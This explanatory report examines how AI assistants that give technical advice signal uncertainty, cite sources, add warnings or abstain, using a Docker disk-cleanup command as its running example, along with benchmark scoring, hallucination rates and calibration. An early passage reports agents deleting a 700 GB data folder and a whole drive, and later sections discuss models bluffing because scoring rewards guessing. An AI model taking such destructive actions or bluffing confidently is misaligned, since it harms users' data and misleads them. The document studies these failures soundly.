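# Uncertainty, Citations and Guardrails in AI Assistants That Give Technical Advice

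## What a product team is choosing between

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions in ordinary language, and people act on many of the answers by typing a command, changing code, wiring a switch or taking a dose. Some answers are wrong, and the person asking often cannot tell which. A company that builds an assistant therefore has to decide how it should behave when an answer may be wrong. The assistant can give only the answer. It can also express doubt, link to a source, warn of a danger, ask for approval before it acts, or decline to answer. Each of these measures protects some users from some errors, but they all have drawbacks, usually that they take users' time or try their patience.

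Suppose a server's disk is almost full, and its administrator asks an assistant for a command to free space. The server runs Docker, software that packages programs into self-contained units called containers. A quick and plausible answer is `docker system prune -a --volumes -f`.

According to Docker's documentation, this command deletes stopped containers, leftover build files, and any networks and images (the templates from which containers start) that no container uses. The `--volumes` option also deletes volumes, which store data that has to outlast the containers. The `-f` option skips the confirmation prompt.

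The danger is that the command may delete data somebody still needs, because Docker counts a volume as unused when no container refers to it. Suppose the administrator removed a database's container yesterday as the first step of an upgrade, leaving the customer records in a named volume with no container attached. A current version of Docker keeps that volume because the command deletes only anonymous volumes, the ones without a name. An older version deletes it, and the administrator did not mention a version. Morley's *Update docs/command output for volume pruning*, a note accompanying a correction to Docker's documentation, places the change at version 1.42 of Docker's API.

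Tom's Hardware has reported at least two accidents of this kind. *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, from August 2026, describes a developer who asked Claude for a script to clear up temporary files left behind by AI agents. While testing the script's safeguards, the model deleted 700 GB of files, which were the developer's entire data folder and a week's work. In the other case, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity wanted to clear a cache and lost the contents of a whole drive. According to the assistant, its command had targeted the root of the drive instead of one folder, and a "quiet" flag had bypassed the Recycle Bin.

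The same advice about the full disk can reach the administrator in six forms.

| Form | What the administrator sees |
|---|---|
| Bare answer | Run `docker system prune -a --volumes -f`. |
| Answer with a hedge | I'm not sure this is safe on older versions of Docker, but `docker system prune -a --volumes -f` should free the most space. |
| Answer with a confidence label | Run `docker system prune -a --volumes -f`. Confidence: medium. |
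| Answer with a link | Run `docker system prune -a --volumes -f`. Source: Docker documentation, "docker system prune". |
| Answer with a warning and a confirmation step | This command permanently deletes stopped containers and may delete stored data that no container is using. Run it now? Approve / Cancel |
| Abstention | I don't know which version of Docker this server runs or which volumes you still need, so I can't recommend a deletion command. |

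An always-answer product gives a bare answer to every permitted question, however unsure the system is. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), a study of several language models, found that 75.3% of the wrong answers carried no hedge. The study also posed questions that lacked a detail needed to answer them, as in the administrator's case. When the models answered such questions anyway, they were wrong 52% of the time, and only 27 of 471 answers first stated an assumption or pointed out the gap. In a February 2026 interview quoted on the blog Conversable Economist, the mathematician Terence Tao complained as a user that "AI tools do not rate their own confidence accurately", which makes them less useful.

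### Telling the devices apart

A hedge is a phrase that expresses uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure, but". The idea comes from linguistics. According to *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), George Lakoff argued in 1973 that concepts have vague boundaries and that hedges make a statement fuzzier or less fuzzy, and Fraser later described hedging as a way for speakers to signal how far they commit themselves to a claim. "I'm not sure this is safe on older versions" is a much better hedge than "I'm not sure, but", which leaves the administrator uneasy with nothing to do about it, because it mentions something they can look up in a few seconds.

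A standing disclaimer is a notice that the assistant can make mistakes. It is the same under every answer, right or wrong, so it can't help a user decide whether to run a particular command. A hedge can help at least a little, since the models in *Wrong with Confidence* hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones.

Confidence indicators show how sure the system is with a label, a percentage or a highlight. Researchers differ on where to draw the line between these indicators and hedges. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) treats percentages, category labels and natural language as three styles of one thing. In *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft review of about 50 papers, Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu group numbers, colour highlights and hedges together as "uncertainty expressions". "Visible uncertainty" is a convenient name for all of these. A highlight can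 mark `--volumes` alone and leave the rest of the command plain, which the label in the table cannot do. But the usefulness of any of these signals depends on its calibration, which is how closely the stated confidence matches how often answers given with that confidence are right.

Unlike a confidence indicator, which gives the system's own estimate, a citation gives outside evidence that the administrator can open and read. Citation support is the degree to which the cited page backs up the claim, and here good support would not be enough. Docker's current documentation confirms that the command spares named volumes, but an administrator with an old installation could follow a genuine link to that accurate page, trust it, and delete the database.

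Warnings and confirmation steps are guardrails, which are product features that limit, interrupt or qualify advice to prevent harm. A warning states a consequence of an action, while a confirmation step requires the user to approve the action before the assistant carries it out. Confirmation steps are therefore useful only where the assistant can act by itself. In a plain chat window, the user already gives a kind of approval by copying the command and running it. Docker has both guardrails built in. Without `-f`, it lists what it is about to remove and prompts the user with "Are you sure you want to continue?" It also never removes volumes automatically because, as its pruning guide explains, that could destroy data. The assistant's bare answer removes a guardrail that Docker's makers included.

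Abstention and refusal look alike to the user, who gets no command either way. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) separates them by cause. A model abstains when it lacks a sufficient basis for a reliable answer, and refuses when a request is harmful or disallowed, even if it could comply. Supplying the missing information can show which has happened. If the administrator adds the Docker version and a list of the volumes that matter, an abstention should turn into an answer, but someone who wants to wipe a server they have broken into should get a refusal however much detail they provide.

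Much of the research literature uses "abstention" both for declining to answer because of doubt and for declining because of policy. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the refusal to answer a query and groups its causes under the query, the model's knowledge and human values. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) gives examples of each. "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" is ambiguous because more than one film has that name. A model can't know the answer to "Who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*?" because the novel doesn't exist. A request for a tutorial on picking a front-door lock conflicts with human values. Using "abstention" for cases of doubt and "refusal" for cases of policy is useful because the remedies differ. If an assistant refuses too often, the team has to revise its rules, but if the assistant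 abstains too often, the team can let it ask a question or look at the server.

Wen and colleagues also formalize the decision. For a query *x* and a draft answer *y*, the system scores from 0 to 1 how answerable the query is, *a(x)*, how confident it is in the draft, *c(x, y)*, and how well the query and draft fit human values, *h*. It withholds the answer completely if any score is 0 and answers in full if all are 1. Otherwise, a function *M*, which the product team can choose, combines the scores to set how far the system holds back. The disk question scores well on *h* and poorly on *a* because the version is missing. The administrator gets a hedge under one choice of *M* and an abstention under a stricter one.

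### What counts as technical advice

Technical advice is an answer that someone will act on and that takes specialist knowledge to check. This excludes poems, which nobody acts on, and spelling corrections, which anyone with a dictionary can check. The disk command meets both conditions. Checking it requires knowing, for instance, that `-a` makes `docker system prune` delete all unused images, but makes `docker volume prune` delete named volumes as well as anonymous ones.

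Health and legal questions matter here because doses and contract clauses also meet the definition, and because much of the relevant user research deals with them. In one experiment that *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites, people answering medical questions with AI access checked facts less and performed worse. Such findings apply only partly to server administration, because an administrator can try a command on a test machine and a patient has no equivalent. The wider research on how people use AI advice has a similar limit. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, most often set in education or business, and found that 20 of them used lay people or crowd workers.

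### Relying too much and too little

Whatever form the advice takes, the user either accepts or rejects it, and the advice is either right or wrong, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | User accepts the advice | User rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Appropriate reliance: the disk has space again and the data is safe | Underreliance: the disk stays full, or the administrator spends an hour finding the same command |
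| **Advice is wrong** | Overreliance: the database is gone | Appropriate reliance: the administrator spots the problem and keeps the database |

Reliance in this sense is a behaviour, while trust is an attitude. Raees and Papangelis stress that the two do not reliably go together, because a person may distrust a system and still have to use it. Knowledgeable users can also overrely on a system. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) gives the example of a programmer who accepts generated code with security holes despite having the expertise to do otherwise.

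The table simplifies real use in a few ways. It counts an administrator who would have typed the same command anyway, although the advice changed nothing. To avoid this problem, 20 of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis had people decide before they saw the advice, so that researchers could count how often it corrected a mistake and how often people kept a right decision despite contrary advice. Advice can also be partly right. Someone who drops `--volumes` and runs the rest has sensibly accepted part of the advice and rejected part of it. Passi and colleagues point out that judging by the outcome can also be unfair to the user. If a person is right 60% of the time at some task and the AI is right 99.999% of the time, following the AI is the better policy, even in the rare case where it is wrong.

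How much harm overreliance and underreliance do depends on what the user can fall back on. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) studied a chatbot for community health workers and argues that overreliance matters more there. A worker who rejects a correct answer still has her training and her supervisors, while one who acts on a wrong answer may give the wrong dose. That argument is persuasive where the fallback is good. *The Decision to Verify* holds that underreliance can do as much harm. For example, if the server's disk fills up overnight and the administrator has no colleague to ask, rejecting a correct command can take the whole service down. For irreversible actions such as deletion, though, overreliance is usually the error to design against first.

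### Four parts of usefulness

"Useful" can mean several things, and one can improve while another gets worse. Arguments about hedges and warnings often go wrong because each side has a different meaning in mind.

Correctness is whether the user ends up doing the right thing. Researchers measure this outcome most often, usually as the accuracy of people's final decisions. In the Raees and Papangelis review, 16 of the 22 experiments recorded that accuracy.

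Any estimate of time saved has to subtract the time spent checking and repairing the AI's answers. In Stack Overflow's 2025 developer survey (reported in ADTmag, 2026), 66% said they ran into AI solutions that were "almost right, but not quite", and 45.2% complained that debugging AI-generated code takes more time. Checking is also normal. In a later Stack Overflow poll (2026), only 1% of respondents used AI alone, while 58% used it together with technical documentation. For those people, a link to the right page may save a search without adding work.

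Users' willingness to return is the outcome a company sees most directly in its own figures, but optimising for it can reward the wrong behaviour. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) suggests that users may prefer an answer to none even when the answer is less reliable, and higher perceived confidence was associated with higher satisfaction. Participants disliked the individual refusals, which in many products would be abstentions, yet their overall ratings of the systems did not differ. A team that tracks only the thumbs-down on single replies will therefore probably overestimate how much abstentions lower users' opinion of the system. Passi and colleagues describe an effect in the other direction, in which users who misunderstand what a system can do gradually lose trust in it and abandon it.

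How much harm an assistant avoids depends on rare, serious events that averages hide. An assistant can answer nearly every question about disk space correctly and still do badly at avoiding harm, because one deleted database outweighs many saved minutes.

The devices affect these four differently. According to Passi and colleagues, first-person hedges can make users more accurate but also slower and less confident in the system. A confirmation step doesn't change whether the command is correct, takes a few seconds every time, and helps only if the administrator reads the warning before pressing Approve. An abstention rules out harm from the assistant's own answer but saves no time. It may also lead the administrator to search the web and find a forum post with the same command and no warning.

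## When a guess is worth more than "I don't know"

Students guess on exams that don't penalize wrong answers, because a blank earns nothing and a guess might earn a mark. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models guess for much the same reason. A hallucination is a plausible statement that is false. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and the fourth, Santosh Vempala, worked at Georgia Tech.

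### How tests reward guessing

Most benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions or tasks on which developers compare models, give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the question is a stranger's birthday, a model that names any date has a 1-in-365 chance of a point, and a model that abstains has no chance. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that, under this kind of grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about which answer is right. Multiple-choice tests make guessing even more attractive. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that on MMLU, which has four options per question, a model that knows nothing can expect a quarter of a point per question by picking at random.

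The next premise is that the influential benchmarks work this way. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular ones and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine is SWE-bench, in which a model tries to fix a real software fault and succeeds if the fix passes a set of tests. Adding an honest note about what the fix may break doesn't change the score. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers from 1 to 10, but its grading instructions suggest that "I don't know" may still score below a fair answer that contains a falsehood.

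The last premise is that developers use these scores to guide their work. Kalai and colleagues imagine two models with the same knowledge. Model A signals its uncertainty and never hallucinates, while Model B guesses whenever it is unsure. Model B scores higher on nearly every benchmark, so a developer who wants a high ranking will prefer it. A few extra tests for hallucination won't change that preference as long as the main benchmarks favour Model B, so Kalai and colleagues want to change how those are scored.

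The paper has a separate explanation for where the false statements come from. In pretraining, a model learns the patterns in a huge collection of text. Some facts follow no pattern, so the model can only memorise them, and it may have seen them too rarely to do so. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong immediately after pretraining. Many technical facts are like birthdays in this respect, such as the version of Docker's API in which a deletion command stopped deleting named volumes.

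A model that lacks a fact doesn't have to invent one. Kalai and colleagues note that a program would never hallucinate if it answered only from a calculator and a database of answers, and replied "I don't know" to everything else. They explain later training's failure to teach models to abstain by the way benchmarks are scored. A search engine gives the model more information but doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a guess still scores better than "I don't know" when the search is inconclusive.

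### Putting a price on errors

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold, *t*, in the instructions for each question. The model should answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points.

The penalty has this odd form because it makes the threshold come out right. Suppose the model's answer has a probability *p* of being correct. Its expected score from answering is

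*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*), which simplifies to (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*).

Since 1 − *t* is positive, the expected score for answering is above zero exactly when the confidence *p* is greater than the threshold *t*. Abstaining scores zero, so answering is better than abstaining only in that case.

| Threshold *t* | Penalty for a wrong answer | When answering pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Always (ordinary grading) |
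| 0.5 | 1 | Above 50% confidence |
| 0.75 | 3 | Above 75% confidence |
| 0.9 | 9 | Above 90% confidence |

(The paper prints a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but its own formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 belongs to a threshold of two-thirds.)

Exams have long penalised wrong answers, including several Indian entrance exams and, in earlier years, the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues add that the instructions should state the confidence threshold for answering, and that the rule should apply to mainstream benchmarks such as SWE-bench, not only to specialised ones. If the penalty is hidden, no single way of behaving is best, because higher penalties favour more cautious models. A model that is told the penalty can adjust to it and do best at every threshold.

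An assistant that is unsure of a specific answer can sometimes give a less specific one instead of saying "I don't know." Kalai and colleagues use the term "behavioral calibration" for giving the most useful response in which the model is at least *t* confident. That response might be "sometime in autumn" instead of a date. For the administrator with the full disk, it could be `docker system prune` without the `--volumes` option.

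### Two models on the same test

OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), which accompanied the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini (older) |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini beats gpt-5-thinking-mini by two percentage points. But suppose each right answer earns one point and each wrong answer loses *k* points. Out of every 100 questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini then scores 22 − 26*k* and o4-mini scores 24 − 75*k*, so gpt-5-thinking-mini is ahead once *k* is greater than 2/49, or about 0.04. The threshold is this low because o4-mini attempted 51 more questions per hundred than the more cautious model but got only two more right.

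This comparison is a good illustration of what accuracy scores hide, but it doesn't show that gpt-5-thinking-mini is safe. The model attempted 48 of every hundred questions and got 26 of those wrong, or 54%. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, it scores −4, which is far better than o4-mini's −51 but worse than the 0 a program would score by always replying "I don't know". The comparison also doesn't test the theory about benchmarks, because the models come from different generations and OpenAI does not say how much of the difference is due to a change in how it scored them.

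### The full disk in minutes

The same arithmetic works for advice if minutes replace points. As an invented example, suppose the assistant is 80% confident in its command for the disk question. A right answer saves the administrator 20 minutes, and a wrong one means spending 240 minutes restoring a database. Suppose too that a two-minute check, such as listing the server's volumes and looking for any that matter, catches 90% of the errors before they do damage.

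| Response | Expected value in minutes |
|---|---|
| Bare answer | 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 240 = −32 |
| Abstention | 0 |
| Answer with the check, if the administrator runs it | 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 0.1 × 240 − 2 = +9.2 |

With an 80% chance of being right, the bare answer is much worse than no answer. In general, a bare answer is better than none only when confidence exceeds *c*/(*c* + *g*), where *c* is the loss from a wrong answer and *g* the gain from a right one. Here a wrong answer wastes 240 minutes and a right one saves 20, so the threshold is 240/260, or 92%. The check lowers the threshold to about 59%, because most wrong commands then waste two minutes instead of four hours.

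All of that depends on administrators running the check. For those who skip it, the response is in effect a bare answer. If a share *s* of administrators run it, the average value is 9.2*s* − 32(1 − *s*), which is above zero only when *s* is more than about 78%. If three in four run it, abstaining would be better. A team that doubts its users will be so careful can have the assistant ask for the list of volumes first and give the deletion command only after receiving it.

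The result depends on what administrators do after the assistant abstains. Abstaining is worth zero if they then find a safe command alone. If a quarter of them instead copy an equally risky command from a forum, abstaining is worth −8 minutes on average, and the share who must run the check falls to 58%. The result also depends on whether the assistant is right 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence, which is a separate and difficult question.

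The ranking can change with the stakes. On a test machine with nothing valuable on it, a wrong answer might waste 10 minutes. The bare answer is then worth +14 minutes, and adding the check lowers that to +13.8. So a warning that saves one administrator's database slightly slows down another who asked the same question.

### How current models score when errors cost points

The best-known test of this kind is *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the testing company Artificial Analysis. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields that include software engineering, health and law. Models answer without search or other tools. They are told to answer only when confident and that it is better to abstain than to be wrong. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so an error subtracts as much as a right answer adds, which corresponds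 to *t* = 0.5 in the terms of Kalai and colleagues.

The first results, in November 2025, were poor. Claude 4.1 Opus led with a score of 4.8, and only three of the 36 models scored above zero. As Jackson and colleagues acknowledge, a model that abstained from every question would have come fourth. GPT-5, at its high setting, tied for the highest share of right answers, at 39%. But its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all the questions it failed to get right, was 81%. Together, these figures give it a score of about −10.

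Scores have risen a great deal since. Earlier in 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with a score of 33. In October the company removed the questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Even so, the new version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, now lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 67, with 79% of its answers right.

With 79% of the answers right, a score of 67 implies that about 12% were wrong and about 9% were partly right or abstentions. Claude Fable 5.2 therefore gave a wrong answer to roughly 57% of the questions it failed to get right. The same calculation gives 49% for Claude 4.1 Opus a year earlier, but the two versions of the test differ, so the gap may mean little. The leading score seems to have risen because models can answer far more questions correctly, and there is no sign here that the leader has become better at abstaining when it lacks the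 answer. *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI article on an earlier model in the family, reports a similar pattern in Claude Fable 5, which came first on the overall score and on accuracy but 15th on avoiding hallucination.

Other models abstain much more readily. Two Gemini 4 models have the lowest hallucination rates on the current test, at 4%, and LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is third at 8%. OpenAI's post observes that recognizing its limits can be easier for a small model, because a model that has learned no Māori can say so, whereas one that has learned a little must estimate how reliable its answer is. A low hallucination rate therefore doesn't guarantee useful answers. In the 2025 results, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a fairly low rate of 26%, but it answered only 16% of the questions correctly and gave more wrong answers than right ones.

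Developers now report similar figures in system cards, the documents on safety and capability that they publish with new models. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model got 60.1% right on a set of hard questions written by people and was unsure on 12.9%. It got the remaining 27% wrong, which is nearly a third of the questions it attempted.

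Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model abstains less than its predecessor, Mythos 5. It gives more right answers, but also about as many additional wrong ones. Its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, is slightly lower, by an amount within the margin of error. For users who lose twelve times as much from an error as they gain from a right answer, as in the disk example, the change would make the model much worse.

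The same caution applies to the top of the ranking. With a penalty of 9 (a threshold of 0.9), Claude Fable 5.2's results would be worth 79 − 108 = −29, well below the score for abstaining on every question. This comparison is a little unfair, because the model might have abstained more if it had been told about the higher penalty. It also had to answer hard questions from memory, while an assistant advising on Docker can usually look things up.

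### Do the scoreboards cause the guessing?

Benchmarks reward guessing as a matter of arithmetic, but it is much less certain that this is why deployed models guess. In its own post, OpenAI concedes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" and claims only that they set the wrong incentives. The 2025 paper contains a proof about the best way to take a test and a survey of ten benchmarks. It lacks the experiment needed to test the argument, which is to train the same model under two scoring rules and see whether the guessing stops.

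Benchmarks can affect a model's behaviour in at least two ways. A developer can use the scores to choose which model to release, or can train a model on the benchmark's questions and reward it for each right answer. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* argues that new scoring rules would change which models developers choose, but would change training only where a benchmark is also used as training material. In those cases, the habit of guessing may spread to other tasks. The paper cites work by Yin that used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, for training and gave no reward for declining to answer. This training led to hallucinations in tasks that involve software tools.

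People's preferences are a rival explanation for why assistants bluff. Many developers train assistants on people's ratings of answers, usually through a reward model, a second model that learns to predict those ratings. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones and that reward models inherit the preference. If so, an assistant could learn to bluff even without benchmarks, and rescoring every leaderboard would not remove this cause. Kalai and colleagues reprint a chart that fits either explanation. It shows that GPT-4 is well calibrated before reinforcement learning, the stage of training that works through rewards, and less so afterwards.

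One part of the proposed reform has already happened. Artificial Analysis includes AA-Omniscience among the nine tests in its Intelligence Index, a widely quoted overall ranking, so wrong answers now count against a model there as well as on the specialised test. If the theory is right, hallucination rates should fall as developers compete on the index. The Gemini 4 models fit this prediction and Claude Fable 5.2 does not, which is too little evidence to show whether the theory is right.

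The reform also assumes that a model will act on a stated threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this on short factual questions with 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have produced many more abstentions, but the rate fell by 0.8 percentage points, which suggests that the models were responding to the option to abstain and hardly at all to the threshold.

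Poor self-knowledge can't be the whole explanation. In another test, Moon gave the models the probability that a candidate answer was correct, so they only had to compare two numbers. They scored 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. Training one of the models on examples with different thresholds helped only partly. A version trained on four thresholds answered less often as the threshold rose, but it often didn't follow the rule it had been trained on.

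Larger models do better, but still not well. Moon reports that in a 2026 follow-up by Kalai and colleagues, four leading models abstained more as the stated threshold rose. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored lower than they would have by always abstaining.

For a product team, the practical alternative is to let ordinary software decide whether to show an answer. The software can ask the model how likely its answer is to be correct, adjust that figure using questions with known answers, and show the answer only if the result exceeds *t*. In Moon's tests this guaranteed that a higher threshold never led to more answers. But when Moon fitted the adjustment on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, the method did worse at a threshold of 0.75 than giving the model the option to answer "I abstain". A team that tunes such a filter on general knowledge questions has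 little reason to trust it on server administration.

### Who chooses the threshold

Kalai and colleagues mostly set this question aside. They write that the penalty would ideally reflect the likely harm from an error, but they call that "impractical" because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. They argue that a benchmark's thresholds can be somewhat arbitrary or even random as long as the instructions state them. That is a sensible way to compare models, but it doesn't help a company that runs an assistant, because someone has to choose a threshold for an administrator who hasn't given one.

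AA-Omniscience uses the same threshold, 0.5, for a question about a drug and a question about a programming language. That threshold corresponds to a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. With this penalty, Claude Fable 5.2, which gets 79% of the questions right and 12% wrong, scores 67, while an imaginary model that gets 50% right and only 2% wrong scores 48. If the penalty is above 2.9, which corresponds to a threshold of about 0.74, the imaginary model scores higher. A hospital pharmacy and a student with a hobby project could therefore need different models, even if both read the ranking correctly.

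A company choosing a threshold for its own product also has a stake in the choice, since abstentions may drive users away. The fairest approach is probably to vary the threshold with the action: low for a command that only displays information, higher for one that changes settings, and highest for one that deletes data. The assistant can often identify which kind of command it is about to recommend, but not always what the command will be run on.

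Kalai and colleagues leave such cases out of their theory, which treats all errors as equally bad and doesn't cover questions whose right answer depends on facts missing from the prompt. The disk question has both complications. With the invented figures above, a bare answer needs 92% confidence on the server that holds the customer database but only 33% on the test machine, and the administrator may type the same words in both cases. An assistant can get the two facts that matter most with one extra message, by first asking which machine it is and which version of Docker it runs.

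## Whether an assistant can tell when it is likely to be wrong

The arithmetic for the full disk assumed that an assistant reporting 80% confidence is right 80% of the time. If that is false, a percentage or a hedge can do more harm than good. To show doubt usefully, a product needs a confidence estimate for each answer that tends to be lower when the answer is wrong. Researchers judge these estimates by two standards, and an assistant can meet one while failing the other.

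### Calibration and discrimination

To measure calibration, researchers group answers by stated confidence and compare that confidence with the share of the group that was right. For example, if an assistant answers ten questions about servers with the same stated confidence and gets seven right, they compare that confidence with 70%.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
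| 90% | 4 | 4 | 100% | 10 points |
| 80% | 3 | 2 | 67% | 13 points |
| 60% | 3 | 1 | 33% | 27 points |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, with each group weighted by its size:

0.4 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.133 + 0.3 × 0.267 = 0.16

The stated confidence is therefore off by 16 percentage points on average. Ten answers are far too few for a reliable measurement, because one more right answer in the bottom group would cut its gap from 27 points to 7.

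Suppose a second assistant also gets seven of the ten right but says "70%" every time. Its calibration error is zero, yet its percentages don't help anyone choose which answers to check. An administrator with time to check three answers could pick the first assistant's three 60% answers and find two of the three errors. With the second, the administrator would have to pick at random and would find 0.9 errors on average.

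The second assistant lacks discrimination, the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, explain it as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The example has 7 × 3 = 21 such pairs. The first assistant ranks 16 correctly, ties on four and gets one backwards. With each tie counted as half, its AUROC is 18/21, or 0.86. The second assistant ties on all 21 and scores 0.5, the same as chance.

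The Brier score reflects both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. The first assistant scores 0.164 and the second 0.21, so the first does better despite its worse calibration.

A product team should usually worry more about poor discrimination than poor calibration, because calibration is easier to fix. If answers labelled 60% are right only a third of the time, the team can display "33%" instead. But if an assistant's confidence scores don't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, relabelling the scores won't help.

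This kind of correction works only for questions like those the team used to make it. Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026) describes tests by UNESCO and University College London in which models averaged 88.6% correct in English and 78.3% in Swahili. If a model stated the same confidence in both languages, confidence labels corrected for English would overstate its accuracy in Swahili by about ten percentage points.

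### Token probabilities

There are four main sources for a confidence estimate, and they differ in cost and in who can use them.

| Source | Extra cost | Who can obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Almost none, since the model calculates them anyway | The model's maker, anyone running an open model, and customers of services that release them |
| Stated confidence | A few more words of output | Anyone |
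| Agreement among repeated answers | A full answer for every repeat | Anyone |
| Check by a second model or a search | At least one more model call, plus the time to search | Anyone with a second model or suitable documents |

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. A product can average the probabilities of the tokens that the model wrote. It can also calculate the entropy at each step, which is higher when the probability is spread more evenly over many tokens.

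These figures measure a model's uncertainty about the next token, which is only loosely related to its uncertainty about the facts. A model may seem unsure of a correct answer because it divides its probability between "deletes" and "removes", or be almost certain of a mistake that was common in its training text. *Code-MUE* (2026) notes that such measures correlate only weakly with correctness in some settings. Training can also distort them. GPT-4's calibration, for example, got worse after reinforcement learning.

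A team that builds on another company's model may not be able to use token probabilities, because commercial services often withhold them from customers (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, *ConfidenceBench*, 2026).

### Stated confidence

The simplest alternative is to ask the model for a number from 0 to 100 along with its answer. ffrench-Constant and colleagues did this with 15 models and 200 multiple-choice questions. Some questions were long calculations or puzzles about moving objects. Others asked for an exact word from a well-known book, or for something a model could not know, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

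With four options per question, guessing at random and stating 25% confidence would earn a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did much better, at 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer, who scored 0.105 with internet access and a minute per question. But five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and recent model, scored 0.367. Within each generation the larger model scored better, so a company that switches to a cheaper model may also lose a usable confidence signal.

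Newer models still differ widely in how well they can tell when they are likely to be wrong. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave six companies' leading models 41 questions about invented financial documents, three times each. When the folder held only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 of its answers. Its average confidence was 98.5%, but 83% of the answers were right. In practice, its confidence was too high and varied too little to help a user tell which answers were wrong.

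Claude Fable 5's stated confidence was more informative. It was right 95% of the time when it stated 90% or more, but only 65% of the time when it stated between 80% and 89%. A user would probably read 86% and 94% as much the same, although accuracy differed by about 30 points between the two ranges. A product team that had measured this could show a clearly different label for each range.

The audit is small, with only 20 answers in that lower group, and its automatic grader marked some right answers wrong because of their format. These grading errors affect the most striking result. When Sánchez added irrelevant documents to the folder, the six models stated confidence of 80% or more in 72% of the answers graded wrong. A provisional correction to the grading lowered that figure to about 50%, which is still high.

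Results in mathematics are similar. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) had models fill gaps in proofs. The three best-calibrated models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, had calibration errors of 0.12 to 0.13. Almost all the models were worst calibrated when they stated high confidence, where a user is least likely to check. Accuracy was a poor guide to calibration. Claude Opus 4.5 got only 41% of the tasks right, while Gemini 3, the second most accurate model, had a calibration error of 0.27.

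The confidence that small commercial models state is a poor guide to whether their answers are right. *When Words Fall Short* (2026) reports that the AUROC of stated confidence on mathematics problems was 0.58 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.64 for GPT-5 mini and 0.69 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The paper's own method, which combines a model's written reasoning with features of its internal state, reached 0.88, though it had the advantage of training on similar problems. So a model may contain information about whether its answer is right even when its stated confidence is nearly useless, but customers of a closed model usually can't get at that information.

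### Agreement among repeated answers

Models choose tokens partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. A product can run the question several times and use the share of attempts that produce the most common answer as its confidence estimate. If seven of eight attempts produce the answer that a command keeps named volumes, the estimate is about 88%. Running the attempts in parallel limits the delay, but the company pays for all of them. For open-ended questions, the product must also check whether differently worded answers mean the same thing.

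Del and colleagues tested this on three mid-sized open models that reason at length before answering. They also tried averaging the agreement score and the stated confidence. The table gives the AUROC for each method.

| Signal | Attempts | Mathematics | Science and technical subjects | Humanities, including law |
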